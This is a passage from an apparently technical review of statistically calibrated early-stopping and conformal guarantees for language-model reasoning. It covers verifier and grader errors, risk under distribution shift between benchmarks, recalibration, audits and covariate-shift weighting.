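E-valuator instead estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in failing runs than in successful ones. If these two probabilities were known exactly, their ratio would be an e-process and the boundary 1/α would need no calibration. In practice, a logistic regression for each step estimates the chance of success, and E-valuator converts that estimate to a ratio. If 60% of runs succeed and the regression gives the current run a 10% chance, the estimated ratio is (0.9/0.1) × (0.6/0.4) = 13.5.

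Ville's inequality may not hold for an estimated ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues tried a randomized version of the 1/α boundary, and it exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate on four of six datasets. E-valuator therefore uses further successful runs to set its boundary. A run raises an alarm exactly when its largest ratio exceeds the boundary, so the exact binomial method needs only each run's maximum to give a safe boundary. Each whole run again counts as one unit.

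The method needs verifier scores for past runs and a label for whether each run succeeded, but no labels for individual steps. It needs both successful and failed runs to learn the ratios, and enough successful runs to set the boundary. For a false-alarm rate of 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues allow 9% for the boundary and a 1% chance that calibration fails, which requires at least 49 successful runs. If half of all runs succeed and half of the data is used to learn the ratios, the method needs about 200 labelled runs in total.

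On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results at a permitted false-alarm rate of 40% were:

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomized 1/α boundary | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score, calibrated boundary | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The last two rules both stayed within the limit, but E-valuator stopped more than twice as many failing runs as the other. The guarantee doesn't cover failing runs that continue, so it doesn't limit how many wrong answers the agent returns.

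The token savings were less impressive. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, or 86% of the original. Skipping 14% of the problems at random would have kept the same accuracy with 86% of the tokens. On the most favourable dataset, E-valuator kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The verifiers were weak, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A better verifier would probably catch more failing runs at the same false-alarm rate.

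## What the guarantee averages over and whose grading it trusts

A certified stopping rule limits the error rate only for one population of questions, one model and one grader. The guarantee may no longer hold if an operator changes any of these, even unknowingly. Even when nothing changes, the error rate is an average and includes only the errors the grader detects.

### Exchangeability in practice

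For an operator, the requirement of exchangeable or independent questions comes down to five conditions:

| Condition | Example of a breach | Step of the proof that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of questions | A tutoring service calibrates on homework, and then students start sending exam questions | The calibration losses no longer have the same average as losses on the questions served |
| Same model version | The provider replaces the model but keeps its name | The losses describe a model that no longer runs, so their average can differ from the new model's |
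| Same prompt and sampling settings | An engineer raises the temperature, which makes samples more random | The same threshold now stops at different points, so its risk is no longer the one tested |
| Independent questions | The 200 calibration questions are ten rewordings each of 20 originals | The number of losses doesn't follow a binomial distribution |
| No tuning on the calibration set | An engineer tries 20 prompts on the calibration questions and tests only the best | The p-value is valid only for a setting chosen without those answers |

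The argument behind split conformal prediction also fails when the questions, model or settings change, because a new question's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) gives an example in which a method for filtering false claims out of answers could miss its target on text from Qwen3-4B when its thresholds were calibrated on claims written by GPT-4.

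Dependent questions can make the test pass risky rules too often, even if the questions' average difficulty is right. Suppose the 200 questions are ten rewordings each of 20 originals, and a rule fails on either all ten rewordings of an original or none of them. With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the exact test allows up to 12 losses, so the rule passes if it fails on at most one original. A rule with a true risk just above 10% passes about 39% of the time, when it should pass at most 5% of the time.

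Conversations cause a similar problem. Quach and colleagues exclude multi-turn dialogue from their guarantee because successive prompts depend on each other. For example, a user who gets a bad answer may ask again, so hard questions are more common in conversations than among opening questions.

The condition on tuning is probably the easiest to break by accident. Picking the best of 20 prompts has the same effect as testing 20 thresholds without a correction. The engineer can avoid this by choosing the prompt using other questions, or by treating every combination of prompt and threshold as a candidate and correcting for all of them. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) extends the condition to everything that affects the output. If the operator later adds a step that repairs answers, they need to recalibrate the whole procedure.

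### What an average can hide

Suppose that 80% of questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 41%. The risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 41% = 9%,

which meets a 10% target. But a user with a hard question gets a wrong answer two times in five, and hard questions account for about nine-tenths of all errors. The guarantee is also fragile, because the risk passes 10% once hard questions make up more than 22.5% of the total.

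Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, measured such a gap on GSM8K. They drew five answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with a verifier and kept those that passed a threshold. They then divided the problems into five equal groups by the average score of their answers. With a 95% coverage target, the results were:

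| Answers kept | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that pass one common threshold | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
| Those chosen with a threshold that depends on the problem | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| Only the best-scoring answer | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |

The common threshold met its target overall but fell 15 points short in the worst group. Part of that gap is due to chance, since the lowest of five noisy figures tends to be too low. An adaptive threshold, which depends on the problem, helped, but keeping only the answer the verifier scored highest did nearly as well in the worst group and left the user just one answer to read. On TriviaQA with a 75% target, the common threshold covered 74.9% overall and 56.7% in the worse of two groups. A stricter version of the adaptive threshold raised the lower figure to 74.6% but made the sets about a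 fifth larger.

### Guarantees for one question or one group

Ideally, the error rate would be at most α for each individual question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. In its example, a doctor predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Intervals with 95% average coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. If a method guarantees coverage for every individual patient, whatever the distribution, its intervals must have infinite expected length for almost all patients. The only exceptions are patients whose exact characteristics recur with positive probability.

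The reason is that the calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question. For any distribution, changing the right answer only in a tiny region around that input would almost certainly leave the calibration set the same. The method can't detect such a change but still has to cover the new answer, which could be anything, so it has to include nearly every possible answer. The theorem is about numerical predictions, but much the same problem applies to stopping rules, since long questions rarely repeat word for word. If the loss compares early stopping with full reasoning, the safe but useless solution is to finish the reasoning every time.

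A weaker goal is an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. An operator can achieve this by calibrating to an overall target of αg, because a group of that size with an error rate above α would by itself push the overall rate above αg. For a 10% limit in every group that makes up at least a fifth of questions, the overall target is 2%, which requires at least 149 calibration questions at δ = 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, the average interval length under this approach is essentially the shortest that any distribution-free method can achieve.

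Guarantees become more practical when the operator names a few groups in advance. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately, but this needs enough questions in each one. If 40 of 200 calibration questions are hard, a setting must make no errors on those 40 to pass at α = 10% and δ = 5%. A setting with a true error rate of 3% on hard questions would pass only about 30% of the time.

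Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, use a method that also allows groups to overlap. Each calibration question has a score, which is the strictness it needs to avoid an error. The method gives every group a weight, and a question's cutoff is the sum of the weights of its groups. It chooses the weights by quantile regression, which charges 1 − α for each unit by which a score exceeds its cutoff and α for each unit by which it falls short. At the best fit, a small change in one group's weight cannot reduce the total charge, so

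(1 − α) × (scores above the cutoff) = α × (scores below the cutoff)

within that group, apart from ties. A share α of the group's scores therefore lies above the cutoff. The regression also includes the new question with a trial score, for the same reason that split conformal prediction uses n + 1. With a small random adjustment, the error rate in each group is exactly α, averaged over calibration sets.

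Cherian and colleagues tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They removed doubtful claims and counted an error if more than three false claims remained. With one common cutoff, the error rate varied with how many views a person's page received. With cutoffs set by group, the error rate stayed close to the target in every group, because the method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

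The method requires monotone losses, and the losses along a single chain of reasoning may not be monotone. If they aren't, the operator can test each group separately. The operator also has to identify a question's group before answering it. The operator can easily look up page views, but usually has to estimate a question's difficulty.

### A verifier as stopping signal and as grader

In these methods, a verifier can supply the stopping signal in deployment, or grade the calibration answers and so define which ones are admissible. Its mistakes have very different effects in these two roles.

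A poor stopping signal makes the rule less efficient, but the bound remains valid because calibration measures how often the rule errs with that signal. Rahali and colleagues show this by testing a random score. They had three models write biographies, combined the results with GPT-4o and kept only the claims with the best scores. The target was for 90% of the filtered texts to contain no unsupported claim. The share that met this standard was 90.6% when the score was agreement among the models and 90.3% when it was random. But agreement kept 3.1% of the supported claims, while the random score kept only 0.6%. Both figures are low because each text had about 41 claims, of which only 41% were supported. Even with agreement as the score, 60% of the filtered texts were empty, and these counted as successes.

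A grader's errors do affect the bound. Calibration limits how often the grader rejects every answer in the returned set. Let q be the probability that the set has no right answer but the grader accepts one of its wrong answers. A set without a right answer is either entirely rejected or wrongly accepted, so

true miscoverage ≤ α + q.

The chance of at least one false acceptance grows as the model draws more wrong answers. If the grader accepts each wrong answer independently with probability 2%, it accepts at least one of k wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.98^k. This is about 10% for five wrong answers, 33% for 20 and 55% for 40.

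These errors can make an impossible target look achievable. Suppose the model can never solve 15% of the questions but solves all the others within 40 samples, so true miscoverage is 15%. The grader wrongly accepts an answer on 55% of the unsolvable questions, so measured miscoverage is only 6.7%. Calibration on a large set would probably certify this rule for a 10% target.

The growth is slower if the errors are not independent. For example, if a model repeats one wrong answer 40 times, a grader that always grades identical answers the same way has only one answer to misjudge.

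In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied false acceptances in programming. They drew at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and used its unit tests as the verifier. They checked the solutions that passed against a much more thorough set of tests. False acceptances became more common as the number of attempts grew, because the problems that needed many attempts were harder. Weaker models also produced more of them. For some models, solutions that passed the basic tests were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could bring those models up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so one average false-acceptance rate can be misleading.

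An operator can still use weak tests to decide when to stop, as long as a better grader scores the calibration questions. If a wrong program passes the weak tests and ends the sampling, the better grader counts it as a loss. The certified risk then includes these errors, and q depends only on the better grader.

### How calibration behaves with imperfect grades

Several experiments found that random grading errors make calibration more cautious. If a rule's true error rate is r and each 0/1 loss is flipped with probability ε, the measured rate is

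r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε = r + ε(1 − 2r).

Flipped losses make a rule's error rate appear higher than it is whenever the true rate is below 50%. A rule with a 5% error rate and 10% of its losses flipped appears to have an error rate of 14%, so it would usually fail to qualify for a 10% target.

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues found the same pattern with images in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022). They calibrated on labels from one person, which differed from the majority vote of about 50 people in roughly 5% of cases. Coverage of the majority label rose to about 93%, above the 90% target, and the prediction sets were larger.

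*SCOPE* (2026) calibrates models that judge which of two responses is better. Flipping up to 20% of the calibration labels made *SCOPE* abstain more often, and at 20% many of its configurations accepted almost nothing. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, flipping up to 15% of the labels raised abstention from 25% to 77%.

Systematic labelling errors can instead lower coverage, as they did when Einbinder and colleagues relabelled examples of rare classes as the most common class. They also prove that for any kind of label noise, there is a scoring function for which the noise lowers coverage.

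The results with random errors also don't carry over directly to repeated sampling. In *SCOPE* and the work of Einbinder and colleagues, each case had one label, so errors in both directions mattered. In repeated sampling, a set passes as soon as the grader accepts one answer. If the grader rejects a right answer, the model may produce another right one, but each wrong answer is another chance for the grader to accept one by mistake.

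Rahali and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators on 170 of 200 claims from the biographies. It accepted 9 of the 28 claims that people considered unsupported, which would make a calibrated filter too lenient. It also rejected 21 of the 172 supported claims, which would make the filter stricter, so the net effect is unclear. GPT-5.1 served only as an auditor, and these figures don't measure the errors of GPT-4o, which provided the calibration labels. In a separate check, people found that 83% of 198 claims kept by the filter were supported, close to the 82% to 87% reported by the automatic labels. That is mildly reassuring about individual claims, but the guarantee is about whole texts, and a single undetected error makes a text fail.

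An operator can estimate q directly by having people check the sets returned for a random sample of questions. If they check 149 sets and find none that lacks a right answer but includes a wrong one that the grader accepted, q is at most 2% with 95% confidence.

### From a set to one answer

Even with perfect grading, coverage means only that the set usually contains a right answer. If exactly one of three answers in a set is right, a user who picks at random is wrong two times in three. Sampling and selection errors combine as sampling and filtering errors do in SAFER. If 10% of sets have no right answer, and the user picks a wrong answer from 20% of the others, the final answer is wrong 28% of the time. The gap between coverage and final accuracy can be much larger, as Brown and colleagues found when they picked one answer from 10,000 samples per MATH problem.

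To limit errors in the answer the user sees, the operator should calibrate sampling, stopping and selection as one procedure. For each candidate setting, the operator runs the full procedure on every calibration question, grades only the selected answer and records a loss of 1 if it is wrong. Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can certify settings with this loss because it works with single predictions as well as sets. Conformal risk control generally can't be used, because another sample can change a majority vote from right to wrong. Early stopping of a single chain returns one answer, so its loss already has this form.

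The risk target may now be impossible to meet. If the selected answer is right for at most 80% of questions, no setting can meet a 10% risk target unless the procedure can abstain. The operator then has to decide how to count abstentions. Rahali and colleagues counted them as successes in a test on 60 short questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Their filter scored 90.4% by this measure, but it answered only about a third of the questions, and only 75.3% of those answers were right.

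If users care about the error rate among the answers they receive, the test should use only the questions the procedure answers. For a setting fixed in advance, the number of wrong answers among those questions follows a binomial distribution, so the exact test still applies. Suppose a setting answers 70 of 200 calibration questions, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. If abstentions count as successes, the setting can pass with 12 wrong answers, or 17% of the answers it gives. If the target applies only to the questions answered, it can pass with at most 2.

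Defining the loss on one answer also limits how much false acceptances can raise the true error rate. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and grades only one answer per question, false acceptances add at most two percentage points, however many samples the model drew. This assumes that the selection method doesn't favour wrong answers that the grader would accept. The assumption fails if a procedure selects the answer with the highest score from a verifier and then uses the same verifier as the grader.

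## Measured failures when the questions change

A certified rule can exceed its risk target when the questions it is applied to no longer resemble the calibration questions. A general bound limits the excess, but operators can rarely compute that bound. Experiments that calibrate a rule on one set of questions and apply it to another provide more useful evidence.

### A bound on the excess risk

Let P be the distribution of the calibration questions and Q that of the questions served. The *total variation distance* between them, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. Suppose a tutoring service gets three kinds of question, and only their shares change:

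| Kind of question | Share of calibration questions | Share of questions served |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 40% |
| Algebra | 30% | 30% |
| Geometry | 10% | 30% |

The largest change in probability is for the event "the question is about geometry", which rises from 10% to 30%, so the distance is 20 percentage points.

For a fixed threshold setting and a loss of 0 or 1, "the rule loses this question" is also an event, and its probability is the risk. The risk can therefore change by at most the total variation distance. For a loss L anywhere between 0 and 1, the mean can be written as

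E[L] = ∫₀¹ P(L > t) dt,

which is an average of probabilities. Each of them changes by at most the distance, so their average does too. Hence

R_Q(λ) ≤ R_P(λ) + TV(P, Q).

The model's randomness doesn't add to the distance, because the same model answers both sets of questions. If the tutoring service's risk is at most 5% under P, it is at most 25% under Q. The true worst case in this example is 15%. Geometry questions make up 10% of the total under P, so a rule with a 5% risk can fail on at most half of them. Under Q they make up 30%, and failing on half of them gives a risk of 15%.

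Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for conformal risk control that lets each calibration question have its own distribution. The permitted excess is the sum of the distances between each calibration question and the new one. With 200 calibration questions, each one percentage point away, that sum is 200 points, which is no limit. If the calibration questions share one distribution and the new question is independent of them, the simpler argument above limits the average excess to a single distance. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a similar bound on lost coverage and lets the user put less weight on calibration examples far from the new one.

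Operators seldom know the distance for text, because computing it requires the probability of every possible question under both distributions, and they have only samples. Comparing the samples directly doesn't help, because two samples of long questions from the same distribution would usually have no question in common and so would look as far apart as possible. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls the estimate impractical without the probability densities. *C-RAG* (2024), which bounds the risk of models that retrieve documents before answering, uses a related measure, the Hellinger distance. Its experiments created the shift by reweighting test examples, so the distance could be calculated. The bound remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, that is like an even mix of two kinds of question becoming a mix of 77%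 and 23%.

Even a known distance may be too large to help. GSM8K problems are easy to tell from GPQA-Diamond questions, so the distance between those benchmarks is close to 100 points and the bound doesn't rule out any level of risk. The risk depends only on how the change affects the losses, and the distance between the two loss distributions is never larger than the distance between the two question distributions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller. In one of its examples, the total variation bound can't guarantee 90% coverage at any setting, while the tighter bound can in large samples. But measuring losses or scores on the new questions requires their answers, and an operator with enough answers can recalibrate instead.

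### Moving a rule between benchmarks

Dong and colleagues measured what happens when an operator doesn't recalibrate. They certified a static budget and a learned rule on one benchmark at a 5% target, then applied both unchanged, including the learned rule's classifier, to another benchmark with the same model. They tested 44 ordered pairs of benchmarks in total across four models.

On the benchmark used for calibration, the average lost-correct risk was at most 3.4% for the static budget and 3.6% for the learned rule. On a different benchmark, the risk for each exceeded 5% in 18 of the 44 pairs. The table gives the risks for Qwen3-8B, with the static budget first and the learned rule second. The benchmarks are ordered by the average length of full reasoning, from 1,459 tokens on GSM8K to 6,809 on GPQA-Diamond.

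| Calibrated on | GSM8K | AQuA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2%, 3.6% | 7.9%, 17.8% | 13.0%, 15.2% | 22.6%, 21.6% | 26.3%, 27.4% |
| AQuA | 0.4%, 1.1% | 2.1%, 2.5% | 2.8%, 3.4% | 5.5%, 9.3% | 9.3%, 6.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.5%, 1.5% | 2.8%, 1.6% | 3.1%, 3.1% | 6.0%, 8.2% | 9.8%, 5.3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0%, 0.3% | 0.1%, 0.7% | 1.2%, 1.7% | 2.5%, 2.9% | 4.0%, 4.2% |
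| GPQA-Diamond | 0.0%, 1.6% | 0.0%, 1.8% | 0.2%, 1.8% | 0.6%, 5.8% | 1.8%, 1.1% |

Nearly all the failures are above the diagonal, where the rule moves from shorter to longer reasoning. Across all four models, the static budget exceeded the target in 17 of these 22 pairs and the learned rule in 16. In the opposite direction, the static budget exceeded it in one of 22 pairs and the learned rule in two.

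With Qwen3-8B, 90% of correct answers on GSM8K settle within 768 tokens, but reaching the same share on MATH-500 takes 3,336 tokens. The static budget calibrated on GSM8K cut the average MATH-500 chain from about 4,300 tokens to about 1,250, which was too short for many of the harder problems.

This failure would be easy to miss. The two rules calibrated on GSM8K saved 70.9% and 74.1% of the tokens on MATH-500, whereas rules calibrated on MATH-500 saved 13.7% and 25.2%. An operator who tracked only token use would think the rules were working unusually well. The operator couldn't see the problem in the answers either, because the rule stops the model before it produces the answer that would show the loss.

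A stopping rule calibrated on long reasoning and applied to short reasoning mostly wastes tokens. In those 22 pairs, the static budget saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% for a budget calibrated on the same benchmark it was applied to. The learned rule saved 14.8% instead of 28.0%.

The learned rule failed just as often as a fixed limit, even though it looks at the provisional answers to each question. This is probably because it learned to interpret confidence and agreement on the first benchmark, and those signals are less reliable on harder questions. In the move from GSM8K to AQuA, the learned rule lost more than twice as many questions as the static budget.

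The worst failures all started from GSM8K, whose problems need the least reasoning. The highest risks, 50.8% for the static budget and 45.0% for the learned rule, came from moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 with the version of Qwen 7B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. That model averages 189 reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 2,767 on MATH-500. In the 33 pairs that didn't start from GSM8K, the static budget exceeded the target 7 times, with a highest risk of 11.8%, and the learned rule exceeded it 9 times, with a highest risk of 9.3%.

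Dong and colleagues point out that switching benchmarks, as these tests do, is a larger change than most shifts in a real service's traffic, so 18 failures in 44 pairs is not an estimate of how often a typical service would fail. The direction of the error is probably a better guide. A service should be most concerned when new questions need longer reasoning than the calibration questions did. It can check this without knowing the correct answers by letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of new questions and comparing the lengths with those from calibration.

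### A rule that stayed below its target

Wang and colleagues got a more reassuring result with Conformal Thinking, their method with an upper and a lower threshold. Using Qwen3-8B, they calibrated it on either AIME problems or GPQA-Diamond questions and tested it on the other set. With the correction for small samples, the test risk stayed below the target, even though the model solves a much smaller share of GPQA-Diamond than of AIME. Without the correction, the risk was far above the target.

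They also tested a change in reasoning length within DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, after removing its AIME problems. When the calibration problems needed short reasoning and the test problems needed long reasoning, the lower threshold had trouble controlling its risk. With the correction, the upper threshold controlled its risk well, except when its signal was the number of tokens used. This exception agrees with what Dong and colleagues found, because a threshold on tokens used works like a static budget.

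The lower threshold is sensitive to length because it requires confidence to rise on a schedule measured in tokens. The curve in the earlier example, with a 10,000-token budget, requires a signal of 0.24 after 4,000 tokens and 0.66 after 6,000. If a model's confidence rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over 6,000 tokens, the signal stays above the curve and the model returns its answer. If the same rise takes 10,000 tokens, the signal meets the curve after about 5,400, and the model stops without returning an answer even though its confidence was still rising.

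### How much of the protection was slack

Wang and colleagues use the simple Hoeffding margin as their correction. With δ = 5% and 50 calibration questions, the number in their main test, the margin is 17 percentage points. With 100 questions it would be 12 points. They don't report δ or the number of calibration questions for the shift tests.

With a 17-point margin and a 30% target, a setting passes only if its observed calibration risk is at most about 13%, so the risk on new questions could more than double before reaching the target. The rules that Dong and colleagues tested left much less room for the risk to rise. With an exact binomial test and larger calibration sets, the static budget on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B had an average risk of 3.2% against a 5% target.

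Most of the rises in risk that Dong and colleagues measured were smaller than this margin. The static budget exceeded its target in 18 pairs, and in 10 of them the risk rose by less than 17 points. For the learned rule, the rise was below 17 points in 13 of 18 pairs. All the larger rises were in pairs that started from GSM8K. This comparison is rough, because a looser target would also have produced rules that stop earlier, and their risk might have risen more.

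Wang and colleagues' results give the most direct evidence that the margin mattered. The corrected and uncorrected rules differ only in this margin. The uncorrected rule's average risk stayed near or below the target on unchanged data, but the rule had severe excess risk when the dataset changed. The change of dataset therefore raised the risk, and the corrected rule's margin was wide enough to offset the increase.

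That protection is accidental, because the margin is meant to cover chance variation in the calibration sample. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, to 3.9 points with 1,000 questions, so collecting more calibration data makes the rule more efficient but leaves it less protected against a change in the questions.

The changes in questions also differed, so slack is probably not the whole explanation. AIME and GPQA-Diamond are both hard and tend to need long reasoning, and the short and long problems in the length test came from the same collection. The closest comparison in the table above is the move from MATH-500 to GPQA-Diamond, where both rules stayed below 5%, but not by a wide margin.

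The two teams also counted different errors. Wang and colleagues' upper loss includes wrong answers to questions that full reasoning would also get wrong, so it can rise just because the new questions are harder. Lost-correct risk excludes those questions. Neither team showed that one stopping signal is generally safer than another when the questions change. When Lee and colleagues transferred Conformal Thinking thresholds between tasks, accuracy was much lower at the same token use, which is another reason not to rely on an old calibration.

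### Probes on unfamiliar questions

Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on their hidden-state probes. They trained and calibrated the probes on s1K-1.1, then used them on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. The model was the version of Qwen 32B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They considered all three benchmarks different from the calibration data, partly because s1K-1.1 has open-ended questions, whereas GPQA-Diamond requires the model to compare several options.

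The probes reduced reasoning tokens by at most 20%, compared with up to 60% on held-out questions from s1K-1.1. They still used tokens more efficiently than a fixed limit on AIME 24 and GPQA-Diamond, and about as efficiently on MATH-500. Accuracy on AIME 24 rose slightly, perhaps because stopping early cut off distracting reasoning.

The smaller saving on MATH-500 may be another result of moving from long reasoning to short. The s1K-1.1 questions were chosen to be difficult, so a threshold that is safe for them could be more conservative than MATH-500 requires.

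The consistency probe, which predicts whether the current answer matches the final one, generally kept errors within its target. The correctness probe was overconfident, as it had been on s1K-1.1, probably again because the model cannot solve some questions. Such questions can be common on a new benchmark. With full reasoning, both Qwen3 models that Dong and colleagues tested got more than a third of GPQA-Diamond questions wrong.

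The consistency probe's result is encouraging, but the calibration guarantee doesn't cover it because the test questions came from different sources than the calibration questions. The result also comes from single runs, and AIME 24 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes an error rate by more than three percentage points.

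## Repairs for distribution shift

When the questions change, an operator can restore the guarantee by recalibrating on new questions with known answers. Other repairs need fewer new answers or none, but they rely on assumptions about the change or give a weaker guarantee.

### Recalibrating on new questions

Dong and colleagues tested recalibration on the same 44 pairs of benchmarks. Without it, the static budget and the learned rule had each exceeded a 5% risk target 18 times. For each pair, they repeated the certification on half of the new benchmark's questions and measured the risk on the other half, keeping the learned rule's old classifier. The average risk over 50 random splits was below 5% in all 44 pairs, with a maximum of 3.4% for the static budget and 3.6% for the learned rule.

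The theory predicts this result, because the calibration questions and the served questions again come from one source. The averages over all pairs were:

| | Static budget: risk | Static budget: saving | Learned rule: risk | Learned rule: saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.6% | 31.1% | 7.1% | 30.7% |
| Recalibrated | 2.6% | 20.7% | 2.3% | 19.1% |
| Recalibrated with a retrained classifier | – | – | 2.6% | 24.4% |

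The unchanged rules saved more on average because many of them stopped too early. The recalibrated static budget saved as much as one originally calibrated on the new benchmark. Whether the learned rule saved more than the static budget depended on the model. With the Qwen3 models, the learned rule saved 23.1% with the old classifier after recalibration and 28.2% after retraining, compared with 21.1% for the static budget. With the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, it saved 8.2% with the old classifier and 14.3% after retraining, compared with 19.4% for the static budget.

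Recalibration also needs enough questions. The table shows average savings for the 37 pairs in which the new benchmark had at least 200 calibration questions:

| Calibration questions from the new benchmark | Static budget | Learned rule, old classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| 200 | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Full half (250 to 660) | 23.8% | 21.3% |

With 25 or 50 questions, no setting can pass at a 5% target, so the model always finishes its reasoning. The model recovers about four-fifths of the saving with 200 questions.

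### Auditing a deployed rule

An operator also has to notice that the questions have changed. The answers the service returns don't show which questions the model got wrong because it stopped early, so Dong and colleagues recommend regular audits. For a sample of requests with known answers, the operator lets the model finish its reasoning and checks how often the final answer is right but the answer at the stopping point is wrong.

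An audit needs only one chain of reasoning per question, because the operator can record the answer the stopping rule would have returned and then let the chain continue. Most of the extra computation comes from running the audited requests past the point where the rule would have stopped them.

Grading may cost more than computing, but an operator can get an upper limit on the lost-correct risk without an answer key. On a lost question, the early answer is wrong and the final answer is right, so the two differ. The risk is therefore at most the share of questions on which the two answers differ. This limit can be much higher than the true risk because it also counts questions on which both answers are wrong in different ways or only the early one is right.

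Small audits are noisy. Suppose an operator audits 100 questions and recalibrates if the rule loses more than five. A rule with a true risk of 10% would trigger recalibration about 94% of the time, but a rule with a true risk of 7% would go undetected about 29% of the time. A sound rule with a risk of 3.4% would trigger a false alarm about 13% of the time. With monthly audits, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 80%. An e-process would let the operator check after every audited question without this buildup of false alarms. Dong and colleagues did not test any method for detecting a change.

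### Weighting the old calibration questions

An operator who knows how the mix of questions has changed but has no new answers can correct for *covariate shift* by weighting the old calibration questions. Under covariate shift, the distribution of questions changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given question does not. For a stopping rule, this requires the same model, settings and grader as before.

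Let p(x) be the probability of question x during calibration and q(x) its probability in service. The weight is the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). For a fixed threshold setting λ with loss L, the new risk is

R_Q(λ) = Σ q(x) E[L | x] = Σ p(x) w(x) E[L | x] = E_P[w(X) L].

A weighted average of the old losses therefore estimates the risk on the new questions. Take the earlier rule with an error rate of 1% on easy questions, which make up 80% of the calibration population, and 41% on hard ones. Its risk is 9%. If half of the new questions are hard, an easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a hard one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The new risk is

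0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 41% = 21%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turn these weights into a conformal guarantee. Suppose we see all n + 1 questions and their answers but don't know which question is the new one. If it is question i, the probability of this collection contains q(x_i) for that question and p(x_j) for each of the others. Since q(x_i) = w(x_i)p(x_i), this equals w(x_i) times a product that is the same for every i. Question i is therefore the new one with probability

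w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_{n+1})).

Without a shift, every weight is 1 and this probability is 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary split conformal prediction. With a shift, the threshold is the lowest calibration score for which the scores at or below it have at least 1 − α of the total weight, including the new question's weight in the total.

In the multiple-choice example with ten calibration scores and α = 0.2, suppose that the eight lowest scores came from easy questions and the two highest, 0.62 and 0.90, came from hard ones. For a new hard question, the threshold depends on the mix of questions served:

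| Hard questions served | Weight of easy, hard | Total weight | Weight needed | Weight up to 0.62 | Weight up to 0.90 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1, 1 | 11 | 8.8 | 9 | 10 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.625, 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.25, 4 | 14 | 11.2 | 6 | 10 | none; keep every option |

In the last row, two hard calibration questions are too few to support any threshold. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted questions that would be as informative, is

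(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

With 160 easy and 40 hard calibration questions, the effective sample size is 128 if half of the new questions are hard, and 62 if 80% are hard.

### Estimating the weights

The operator can estimate the weights without knowing the answers to the new questions, by training a classifier to distinguish the new questions from the calibration questions. If the classifier gives question x a probability c(x) of being new, then c(x)/(1 − c(x)) is proportional to the likelihood ratio. The constant cancels in the formula for the probabilities.

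Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five input variables and an artificial shift. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. The true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated with either of two kinds of classifier gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more between random splits than it did without the shift, entirely because the effective sample was smaller.

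Weights are much easier to estimate from five variables than from text. Even in this test, one of the classifiers sometimes gave a point a probability of 1 of being new, which would have made the point's weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. For benchmarks as easy to tell apart as GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, the weights would probably be useless. Weighting can't help with a kind of question that never occurs in the calibration population.

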